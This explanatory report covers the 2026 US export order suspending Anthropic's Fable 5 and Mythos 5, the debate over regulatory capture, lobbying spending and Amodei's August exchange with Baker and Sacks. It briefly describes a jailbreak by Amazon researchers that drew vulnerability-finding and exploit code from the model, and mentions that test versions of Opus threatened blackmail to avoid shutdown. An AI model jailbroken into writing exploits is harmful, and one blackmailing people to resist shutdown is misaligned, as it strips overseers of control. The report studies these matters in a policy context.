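On 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's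 Fable* (2026).

The two sides gave conflicting accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

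Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recalled that Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

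David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a public explanation the next day. In a post summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that exposed Mythos's cyber abilities, that Amodei had refused to fix it or pull the model, and that the government had then acted "reluctantly". Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave another possible motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

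### Anthropic's reply and the return of the models

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop almost all new frontier releases.

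Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. If those results are right, the order did not keep this ability away from foreigners.

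Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but some outsiders agreed. Cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending software normally ask.

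According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found Anthropic's changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

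Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Sources told Axios that there was still no clear process, with timelines, for approving the next models.

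### How the order differed from Amodei's request

Amodei wanted Congress to create the blocking power by law, but Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose an export licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face but noted that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

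An exported chip physically leaves the country, but it is much less clear that a person abroad who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat such access as an export, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. It also points out that one rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, while his order covered foreigners from all countries. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

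The testing also differed from what Amodei had proposed. He wanted any decision to block a model to rest on a third-party assessment, and Anthropic's framework would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer. Amazon would not qualify because it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The framework would also require evaluators to publish their reviews, but Amazon took its findings to officials privately. A US official told Axios that the government also ran its own tests, but Axios did not report any results from them.

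The order applied to only one company, whereas Amodei wanted rules for all large frontier developers. But its restrictions were much broader than those he proposed, because it shut out users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, based on their nationality, whatever they were doing with the model. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner objected that the order kept the models from allied governments just when they were supposed to be using them for cyber defence.

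An administration official defended the focus on Anthropic, telling Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. That may be true of Mythos as a whole, but it does not explain why a jailbreak that revealed only what weaker models could already do required a shutdown.

The order partly matches the essay. Cybersecurity is one of the four risks Amodei names, and he wrote that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed", so he had accepted that a government might recall a model already in use.

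Anthropic's framework and the order differ most in their protection against arbitrary decisions. Under the framework, the agency would have to go to court, hold equally capable models to the same standard and give developers a quick appeal. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). Most of the technical discussion between agencies took place after the models were offline.

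Politics may also have played a part. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) lists, among the grievances against Anthropic, its choice of a cybersecurity expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated it.

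Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had published its proposed protections two days before the order, so it did not invent this distinction afterwards, although the distinction was convenient for a company that had just lost its best product.

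### The stories that replaced the essay

Axios, which had covered the essay at once, did not mention it in its long articles on the dispute on 13, 15 and 16 June or in its report on the settlement on 3 July. The 15 June article was mostly about personalities and quoted a source who complained that Anthropic and the administration "just speak in different languages". Personalities may help explain why the talks failed, but the article did not address Amodei's question of what rules should apply when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

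Other coverage treated the order as a warning to foreign customers. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said having only one option was never a good idea. The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. The Decoder saw the order as the US government asserting control over AI and restricting other countries' access to it.

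In Japan, where large banks had been testing Mythos Preview or arranging access to it, 新田 and 田邉 advised companies to plan for losing an AI model overnight for political reasons. They thought the order would most likely remain a one-off, but did not rule out wider controls on American models. Their timeline lists Amazon's warning right after the release of Fable and omits the essay.

Writers who recalled Amodei's warnings often presented Anthropic as trapped by its own argument. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026), published in The Next Web, gives a timeline that runs from Amodei's January essay to the shutdown.

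### Did Anthropic bring the order on itself?

The most literal version of this charge was *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, published on 14 June by the blogger SE Gyges (2026). Gyges went through the essay's key passage clause by clause and concluded that Anthropic had got exactly what it requested, because the government had blocked a model, Amazon had supplied the third-party assessment, and the risk was cybersecurity. Gyges also argued that the courts already protect against political favouritism, and that Anthropic had never proposed any further protection.

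Gyges is right about the risk but wrong that Anthropic had proposed no further protection. In its framework, Anthropic suggests court approval before the agency acts. Suing afterwards protects a company much less, because it can lose weeks of business before a court hears the case.

TMTPost published a similar charge on 16 June, in an article by the Chinese financial outlet Rongzhong Finance (融中财经). TMTPost's headline called it ironic that Anthropic had begged for regulation and was the first to suffer its 反噬 (*fǎnshì*, literally "biting back"). The writer counted just 48 hours between the plea and the ban. The irony depends on treating an unexplained letter to one company as the same "regulation" that Amodei wanted from Congress.

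The rest of the article is more favorable to Amodei. It points out that his rivals and several respected researchers have also warned about AI, and argues that marketing therefore can't explain the warnings. But it says a "safety accident" led to the order, which makes the jailbreak sound worse than anything made public. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable that had led to harm.

### The Financial Times word count

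On 22 June Ars Technica republished a Financial Times report on critics who thought Anthropic's warnings had helped bring about the ban. The newspaper had analysed what Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, including official statements, social media posts and articles by their chief executives. According to DigitalToday, words related to risk, regulation and safety appeared about 5 times per 1,000 words in Anthropic's output and 0.6 times in OpenAI's.

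| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |
| "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |

The rate per 1,000 words is the better comparison, because the totals also depend on how much each company published. By that measure, Anthropic emphasised these subjects about eight times as much as OpenAI did. But not every use of such a word is a warning. A company that describes its safeguards may be trying to reassure people, and Anthropic could hardly have announced that Mythos finds software vulnerabilities without using the word "vulnerabilities".

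The count also can't show that the warnings caused the order. It measures what two companies wrote, and doesn't cover what officials read, why they acted, or Jassy's conversation with Bessent.

Sacks's post is better evidence. He argued that Anthropic should have taken the jailbreak more seriously, and he cited the company's own campaign to have Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon. So Anthropic's warnings at least gave the government's defenders an argument, though it is unknown whether officials would have acted without those warnings.

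The June essay is unlikely to have caused the order. According to Axios, the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. That was before Amodei published the essay. His earlier warnings about Mythos could still have made officials more nervous.

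Officials blamed Anthropic's behaviour. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. If the officials are right, Anthropic helped cause the shutdown through its handling of the talks on 12 June rather than by asking for a law.

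Some who blamed Anthropic also opposed the order. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, accused Amodei of fearmongering and said he was "reaping what he sowed". But at a trade fair in Paris he compared the order to banning the printing press, as TechCentral.ie (2026) reported. The digital rights group EFF, which was supporting Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, similarly wrote that the company had contributed to public anxiety about its models.

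### Fudan's reading of the essay and the order

Yao Xu and Guo Borui at Fudan University made the fullest attempt to explain the two events together, on 15 June. They linked Anthropic's reputation for safety to its planned share sale, as Fudan's later commentary on the slowdown call also did. In their view, the company was so quick to describe the problem as minor because the jailbreak threatened that reputation.

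Anthropic said that Amazon's technique had unlocked only widely available abilities, and its later tests supported this. The claim was awkward after months of describing Mythos as exceptionally dangerous, but Anthropic was not saying that the model itself was ordinary.

Yao and Guo also see the essay as an attempt to repair relations with the Trump administration. They cite Amodei's support for tighter chip controls and an American-led coalition, and his proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would apply only inside the United States. The last point is somewhat persuasive, because the contract term Anthropic had defended against the Pentagon was not limited to domestic use.

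Otherwise, the essay doesn't look like an attempt to please the administration. Amodei called for mandatory testing a week after Trump had chosen a voluntary system, and for tighter chip controls while the government was trying to export more advanced chips. Anthropic was also still suing the Pentagon.

They conclude that a company that relies too much on state power may itself be restricted when the state extends its control. The order did force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all its customers, American and foreign. But export law applies to every American AI company, so keeping its distance from Washington would not have protected Anthropic.

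## Would the proposed rules favour Anthropic over its competitors?

Anthropic's framework would probably help the company against some competitors, but not against the small start-ups that critics often mention, because it exempts any developer with modest revenue and research spending, however powerful its models. Mid-sized developers would pay a larger share of their income to comply than Anthropic would, and large companies that publish their models' weights could have more trouble meeting the rules.

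### Who accused Anthropic of seeking an advantage

Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser in Washington, made the charge in detail on 24 July in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He thought stricter rules would probably entrench Anthropic "while systematically undermining its competitors", and that Amodei might achieve regulatory capture. He argued that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules. He also quoted the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summed up Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition."

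Miller counts export controls on chips as part of the same plan, but his own account doesn't support the charge. He says the controls pushed China into spending billions on its own chip industry, which would make them a failed policy rather than one that helps Anthropic.

Anthropic faced this accusation before Amodei's essay. In November 2025, the company said it had stopped a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help, and Senator Chris Murphy posted that he was concerned. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun said the goal was to regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had published the weights of its own models, so it also had a commercial interest in the argument.

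David Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker made related accusations on a podcast in August (Fortune, 2026). Amodei replied that regulation did not have to concentrate power.

Two conservative publications returned to the subject in December, but they were responding to an essay Amodei had published on 30 November, which went further than the June one. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei wanted the government to apply "his own proposed regulations" to all frontier AI companies. That phrase hints at self-interest, but a company can write a rule without profiting from it. Terry also noted that Amodei had promoted Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of the measures. This is more relevant to whether the rules would favour Anthropic, because a law would add less to its costs than to those of rivals that had not adopted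 the measures.

Geoffrey Douglas argued in The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) that the government almost certainly understands AI no better than the companies do. The article's subheading is a question about who would benefit most from the rules. The two points are connected because an agency that knows less than the companies would be more open to cognitive capture, in which regulators come to see issues as the industry does.

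Critics make three claims, each with different evidence: testing costs hurt small companies most, controls on release hurt companies that publish their model weights, and frightening warnings help to sell the product.

### Would start-ups have to pay for testing?

Three hypothetical companies illustrate the framework's thresholds, which are more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

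| Invented company | Training compute | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | over 10²⁵ FLOP | $80M | $300M | no |
| Growing developer | over 10²⁵ FLOP | $600M | $300M | yes |
| Rich software company | under 10²⁵ FLOP | $5B | $2B | no |

The start-up is exempt because it falls well short of both financial thresholds, even though it trains on the same scale as the growing developer, whose revenue is enough to bring it under the rules. The software company has far more money than either, but it is exempt because it has never trained a large enough model.

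The financial condition matters because a law with only a compute threshold would reach many start-ups. As a rough calculation, if a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, before salaries, data and failed attempts. Plenty of start-ups can raise that much.

Miller's ten-person start-up would therefore almost certainly be exempt. Amodei writes that teams of only a few people have built businesses with hundreds of millions in revenue, so a company that small might one day be covered, but with more than $500 million in revenue it could afford an evaluator. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* had already pointed out, on the day the essay came out, that the thresholds capture only a small number of companies.

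Anthropic has also raised its proposed revenue threshold, which helps small companies. In July 2025, when it was asking only for transparency, it suggested a cutoff of around $100 million in annual revenue. A developer earning $200 million would have had duties under that proposal but has none under the June framework, although the June duties are much stricter. A company trying to burden small rivals would have lowered the threshold. But Anthropic may simply have copied the $500 million threshold in the state laws.

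The exemption might not last, because an agency would review the criteria every year with advice from industry and others. If the agency lowered the thresholds or started judging models by what they can do, the law could cover the well-funded start-up, and Miller's objection would then be much stronger.

Established companies could also try to influence the agency once it existed. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), the columnist Erick Erickson cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. The board controlled which airlines could fly which routes, so it could protect existing airlines from competition. Amodei bases his proposal on the FAA, which checks whether aircraft are safe. Under the limits Anthropic suggests, an agency could not refuse an AI model because the market already had enough of them. It might still decide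 which evaluators were qualified, and large developers would have a strong reason to lobby over that.

### How the rules could help the largest developers

Among the companies the framework does cover, the larger ones would find it easier to comply. Suppose the required evaluations, reports and security tests cost $20 million a year. That would be 3.3% of revenue for the growing developer with $600 million in revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At that rate, the same cost would be about 0.03% of its annual revenue.

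The real gap would be smaller, because a company with more models and more staff has more to test and protect. Larger companies would also face larger fines, since fines would grow with global revenue. The framework also mentions paying for evaluators from a common industry fund. If companies paid into it according to their revenue, the largest would pay most of the cost, but Anthropic does not say how companies would split it.

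The proposed rules wouldn't give Anthropic much of an edge over Google or OpenAI, which can also afford to comply. The companies most at risk are those that might become the next serious competitor.

The threshold could discourage smaller developers from growing. A developer that spends less than $1 billion on research has no duties at $499 million in revenue and all of them at $501 million. The framework gives developers six months from the law's enactment to engage an evaluator, but it includes no grace period for a company that crosses the threshold years later. Some developers might keep their models just under 10²⁵ FLOP, or sell themselves to a larger company that already has a compliance department. Duties that increased gradually would reduce this problem, and the state laws already have two levels of duties.

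The power to block models could help whichever company is ahead. A market leader banned from releasing new models could usually keep selling its best existing one, whereas a challenger might lose the release it needed to catch up. But the leader is likely to reach dangerous capabilities first, so its models could be blocked first, and its rivals could use the delay to close the gap.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race while it prepared to sell shares. He was responding to a later essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. His point counts more against that proposal than against the June one, because a general slowdown would help keep every company in its current position, while mandatory testing would let a challenger overtake Anthropic as long as its model passed.

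Anthropic has a more direct commercial interest in the provisions on distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. The framework would have developers watch for unauthorised distillation and would create channels for them to report it to the agency and to each other. One reason for this is safety, because a copy might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But these measures would protect Anthropic's investment from cheap imitators even if the copies were harmless.

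### Would open-weight models face a harder test?

LeCun's objection is harder to answer than Miller's point about start-ups. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, so when someone finds a problem, it can add a filter, refuse certain requests or switch the model off, as it did in June. A company that has published a model's weights can't do any of this, because other people already have copies and can remove the safeguards with further training.

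This difference would affect the evaluation of whether a model poses a "significant" risk even with its safeguards in place. A company might pass if it offered a model through its own website, with a filter that screens requests. If it published the same model's weights, the filter would offer no protection, and the evaluator might reach the opposite conclusion. Under the same standard, companies that sell access would therefore pass more often than companies that give their models away.

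Fable 5, for example, differs from Mythos 5 mainly in its safeguards. If Fable 5's weights had been published, a user could have run it without the separate classifiers that screen requests.

The last resort, restricting a model already in use, would also be nearly useless against an open-weight model. An evaluator who knew this might reasonably be stricter with such a model before release.

Even so, Miller goes too far in calling "open-source restrictions" a pillar of the June proposal. The essay doesn't ask for a ban on open-weight models, and small developers could keep publishing theirs without any duties under the framework. Miller cites Amodei's Senate testimony that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path". The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* also notes that Amodei has repeatedly warned against releasing the weights of powerful models. It is therefore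 reasonable to suspect that he favours restrictions, even though the essay doesn't propose a ban.

A stricter test for open-weight models is not unfair in itself, because nobody can take them back once they are released. But it could limit their benefits. Open-weight models give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers, let outside researchers study how the models work, and remain available if a government cuts off access to a company's servers. Anthropic's foreign customers had good reason to value that last benefit after the export order.

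How much Anthropic would gain depends on how evaluators apply the word "significant". If they failed only the few models that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, most open-weight models would pass. If they failed every powerful model whose safeguards a user could remove, large American companies might stop publishing weights altogether, and businesses that wanted the best models would have to pay a company such as Anthropic. The framework does not specify which reading applies, or explain how a US agency would stop Americans from downloading a model that a Chinese company had published.

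### Do frightening claims advertise the product?

Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (13 June 2026) reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are bad. The article was mainly about Anthropic's suggestion that the world might benefit from slower AI development. It opened by noting that Anthropic had made the suggestion days after filing confidentially to go public.

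The timing made the accusation more plausible, as Fudan University's researchers also argued. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) said the filing could put Anthropic on the stock market before OpenAI, which it had just overtaken in value.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarised the theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) as the claim that an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for a company's office work. He thinks this theory and the theory that companies raise safety fears to capture regulation are both clearly false. His first piece of evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety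 research to have a higher priority.

His second point is that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he publicly worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. It is hard to believe that he invented these fears to sell shares in 2026.

Some journalists who distrust corporate statements have reached the same view. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking" their concern.

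But Alexander's evidence mainly shows that the warnings are sincere. Sincere warnings can impress investors as much as cynical ones, and someone who fully believes in a danger can still write rules that suit his own company. The survey also doesn't cover whether $500 million is a fair threshold or how to treat open-weight models.

Some of Anthropic's disclosures are bad publicity for its models. In May 2025 it reported that versions of its Opus model had threatened in tests to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. It also reported that versions had complied with dangerous requests, a problem it said it had since fixed. A bank choosing an AI supplier would not find this reassuring, although the blackmail story also made the model sound remarkably capable.

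The marketing theory also explains less of the June essay than the capture theory does. The essay proposes a detailed scheme of evaluators, court orders and penalties, which a company would need if it hoped to shape the law, for good reasons or bad. Anthropic did not need that detail for publicity, which it got the day the essay appeared, whether or not Congress ever passed a law. Few investors would read the scheme, and it could delay Anthropic's own products.

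### What Anthropic spends on influence

Anthropic has been trying to shape the law. It spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to its official disclosure (Anthropic, 2026), and $1.97 million in the second, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The six-month total of $3.53 million agrees with the figure of just over $3.5 million in Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic spent $3.1 million in all of 2025.

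| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99M |
| Google | $3.57M |
| Microsoft | $2.69M |
| Anthropic | $1.97M |
| Nvidia | $1.25M |
| OpenAI | $1.2M |

Anthropic spent about 60% more on lobbying than OpenAI and a third as much as Meta. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that AI companies' spending jumped again in the third quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again led the big technology companies that quarter, with $5.9 million.

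These totals cover far more than the June proposals. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists AI legislation and standards, export controls, military contracts, energy, health care, jobs and children's safety online. Disclosure forms do not divide the money between subjects or show which side the company took. Anthropic contacted the Commerce and Treasury departments that quarter, though its first-quarter filing listed neither. Commerce issued the export order in June, so some of that contact may have been an attempt to get Anthropic's models back.

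Both filings mention distillation and the AI OVERWATCH Act, an export control bill that Amodei praised in the essay. These items are better evidence of commercial interest than the total, because tighter chip controls and action against distillation would hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors in particular.

Anthropic has given much more to election campaigns than to lobbying. According to the New York Post report *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026), it donated $20 million in February and another $20 million in late July to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. The $40 million total is more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee backing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. He lost to an opponent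 who benefited from attacks by Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI.

Anthropic's spending shows that it cares a great deal about the outcome, but a company would spend this money whether it wanted protection from competitors or from a disaster.

### A rule can help Anthropic and the public

James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat who studies technology policy, told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." That is often true, but such regulation can still be worth having. When a city starts publishing hygiene scores, for example, restaurants with clean kitchens gain customers and fewer people get food poisoning.

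Anthropic could gain in a similar way. Amodei said in February that his company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that it made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than its competitors. A law requiring the others to do the same work would remove that disadvantage. The public would also gain if the work prevented real harm. Karpf, who does not want Amodei to set the pace of AI development, agrees with him that commercial incentives can push companies into a race to the bottom.

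Miller's comparison suggests how to judge the details of the proposed rules. He imagines drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generics never reach the market. Requiring a generic manufacturer to prove that its pills contain the right drug, and that patients absorb it properly, would do a lot to protect patients, though it would also help the original company a little. Requiring the manufacturer to repeat every clinical trial would mostly protect the original company.

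Anthropic's requirement for independent evaluation looks more like the first kind of rule. It exempts small developers, and it would expose Anthropic to published criticism from people who had seen its unredacted reports. The jump in duties at $500 million is harder to defend, because it could hold back a growing rival without making its models safer than a gradual increase would. Justifying the distillation measures would require evidence that copied models are dangerous and not just cheap.

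In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in The New Republic, Noah (2026) argued that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Congress could follow that advice and still use parts of the framework, such as the independent evaluations. It could also phase in the duties as a company grows and write a separate test for open-weight models with help from people who publish them.

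## What did Amodei and his investor critics say to each other in August 2026?

In mid-August, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in an argument on the social network X with the technology investors Gavin Baker and David Sacks. They said his approach would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and politicians. He replied that good rules could limit those companies' power, and that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation.

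Baker is managing partner and chief investment officer of the investment firm Atreides Management. Sacks co-hosts the podcast All-In. By early June, Fortune (2026) was calling him the Trump administration's former AI czar, but 高 (2026), in *分散还是集中？* ("Disperse or concentrate?"), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives his post in August as co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Describing him only as a former official would therefore leave out that one of Anthropic's loudest critics was still advising the president.

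### The "only private company" remark

The argument began with the All-In episode of 14 August. Baker said "multiple people I trust" had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the US government alone would decide who could use extremely powerful AI. Sacks called it "hubristic".

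The claim is hearsay. Baker did not say he had heard the remark himself, and the wording changed as the story spread. In 高's version, Amodei said it inside the company and made an exception for governments. Even if Amodei did say something like it, he could have meant it as a boast or a warning.

Anthropic's staff denied the claim. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, called it "completely false". Sasha de Marigny, the company's chief brand and communications officer, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Baker then thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight", which comes close to withdrawing the claim. But he added that several serious people in Silicon Valley believed some version of it because it matched Amodei's public messaging. That point concerns Amodei's reputation and could be true even if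 he never made the remark.

Amodei did not mention the remark in his reply, as Sacks soon pointed out. His silence proves little, since two colleagues had already denied that he made the remark. But they can't know everything he has said, so a denial from him would have been stronger evidence.

### Baker's two options

Baker then set out what he saw as the real issue, in a post that TechFeed, a Japanese site, summarised from an article in The Decoder. He argued that if AI is dangerous, society has only two options, depending on whether spreading it or concentrating it is the greater danger. It can limit AI to a few companies and politicians, or spread it as widely as possible. He preferred to spread it, arguing that trusting an absolute power to look after humanity has rarely ended well.

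On the podcast he had made an economic case for the same view, according to Shortform (2026), which summarises podcasts. American companies have often adopted open-source software to avoid depending on one big supplier, and he expected them to do the same with AI. He predicted that open-source models would handle 80% of AI use by volume and frontier models 20%, though those would capture 65–85% of the economic value. He thought this would prevent a monopoly. It might, but by his estimates frontier companies would still get most of the money, which they could spend on chips for their next models.

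Baker also said Amodei had failed to get the regulation he wanted and that his campaign could instead stir up opposition to data centres. He wanted Amodei to talk more about benefits such as new medicines, while staying open to regulation if it proved necessary.

### Amodei's reply on regulation

Amodei posted a two-part reply on X on 15 August, which TechFeed counted as his fourth post of the year. In the first part, he called Baker's two options a false choice. He wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to treat regulation, regulatory capture and concentration of power as the same thing, while many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power that benefits ordinary people. He didn't fully accept the second view either, because so much depends on what the regulation says.

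Amodei mainly argued that fair procedures can spread power out. Courts can seem stuffy and elitist, but they protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice. He wrote that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people".

He also defended Anthropic's record, saying it tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. For example, the testing process Anthropic had recommended to the White House and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would put frontier models through harder tests than weaker ones. Another example was "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about slowing AI development. Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the very best models and let the others catch up.

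In his remaining example, he wrote incorrectly that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. Unlike Anthropic's own framework, the law still gives them some duties if they train very large models.

Amodei's most important point was that AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to regulation. He blamed scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. He wrote that open-weight models help somewhat, but they shift power towards whoever has the most chips, roughly the frontier companies again and perhaps the chip makers. If he is right, leaving AI unregulated would not distribute power as widely as Baker wants.

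But this answer is incomplete, because building a model and using one are different kinds of power. Someone who downloads a model's weights can't train its successor, but can keep running the model on rented computers whatever its developer later decides. Baker's case is stronger when applied to the power to use models.

Amodei also denied that his campaign had failed. He supported the Trump administration's reported plan to test frontier models before deployment, and open-weight models as they approached the frontier. Six months earlier, he wrote, most of the industry was still pushing to override all state AI laws with no federal system in sight. He added that he would need to see the plan's details. Benzinga noted a report from the same month that the White House would exempt open-weight models from the testing.

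Finally, he backed an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under federal supervision. The idea is compatible with the June essay, which allowed for government-authorised private evaluators. But it makes the suspicion of regulatory capture harder to dismiss, because AI companies would pay for their own examiner.

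### Amodei's reply on talking about risk

In the second part, Amodei rejected the charge that his messaging had been "disproportionately negative". According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he pointed to his essays, which cover benefits as well as risks, and said that people who post clips of him often make him sound gloomier to attract clicks.

Amodei agreed that the public dislikes AI and that this is a big problem, but he did not think warnings from him or other AI leaders were the main cause. He called the problem "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, in the central passage of his reply, which the programmer Willison (2026) copied onto his blog the next day. He wrote that ordinary people suspect that companies, governments and the technology industry are always "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

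Amodei therefore saw no use in a cheerful advertising campaign. He said people had heard so often that AI will cure cancer that most now thought the promise was deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Anthropic was doing more work in biology and medicine, where he saw "early glimmers" of results. Until there was more to show, he would be honest about the risks. He argued that honesty was right in itself and no worse for public trust than distracting people from dangers they already sensed.

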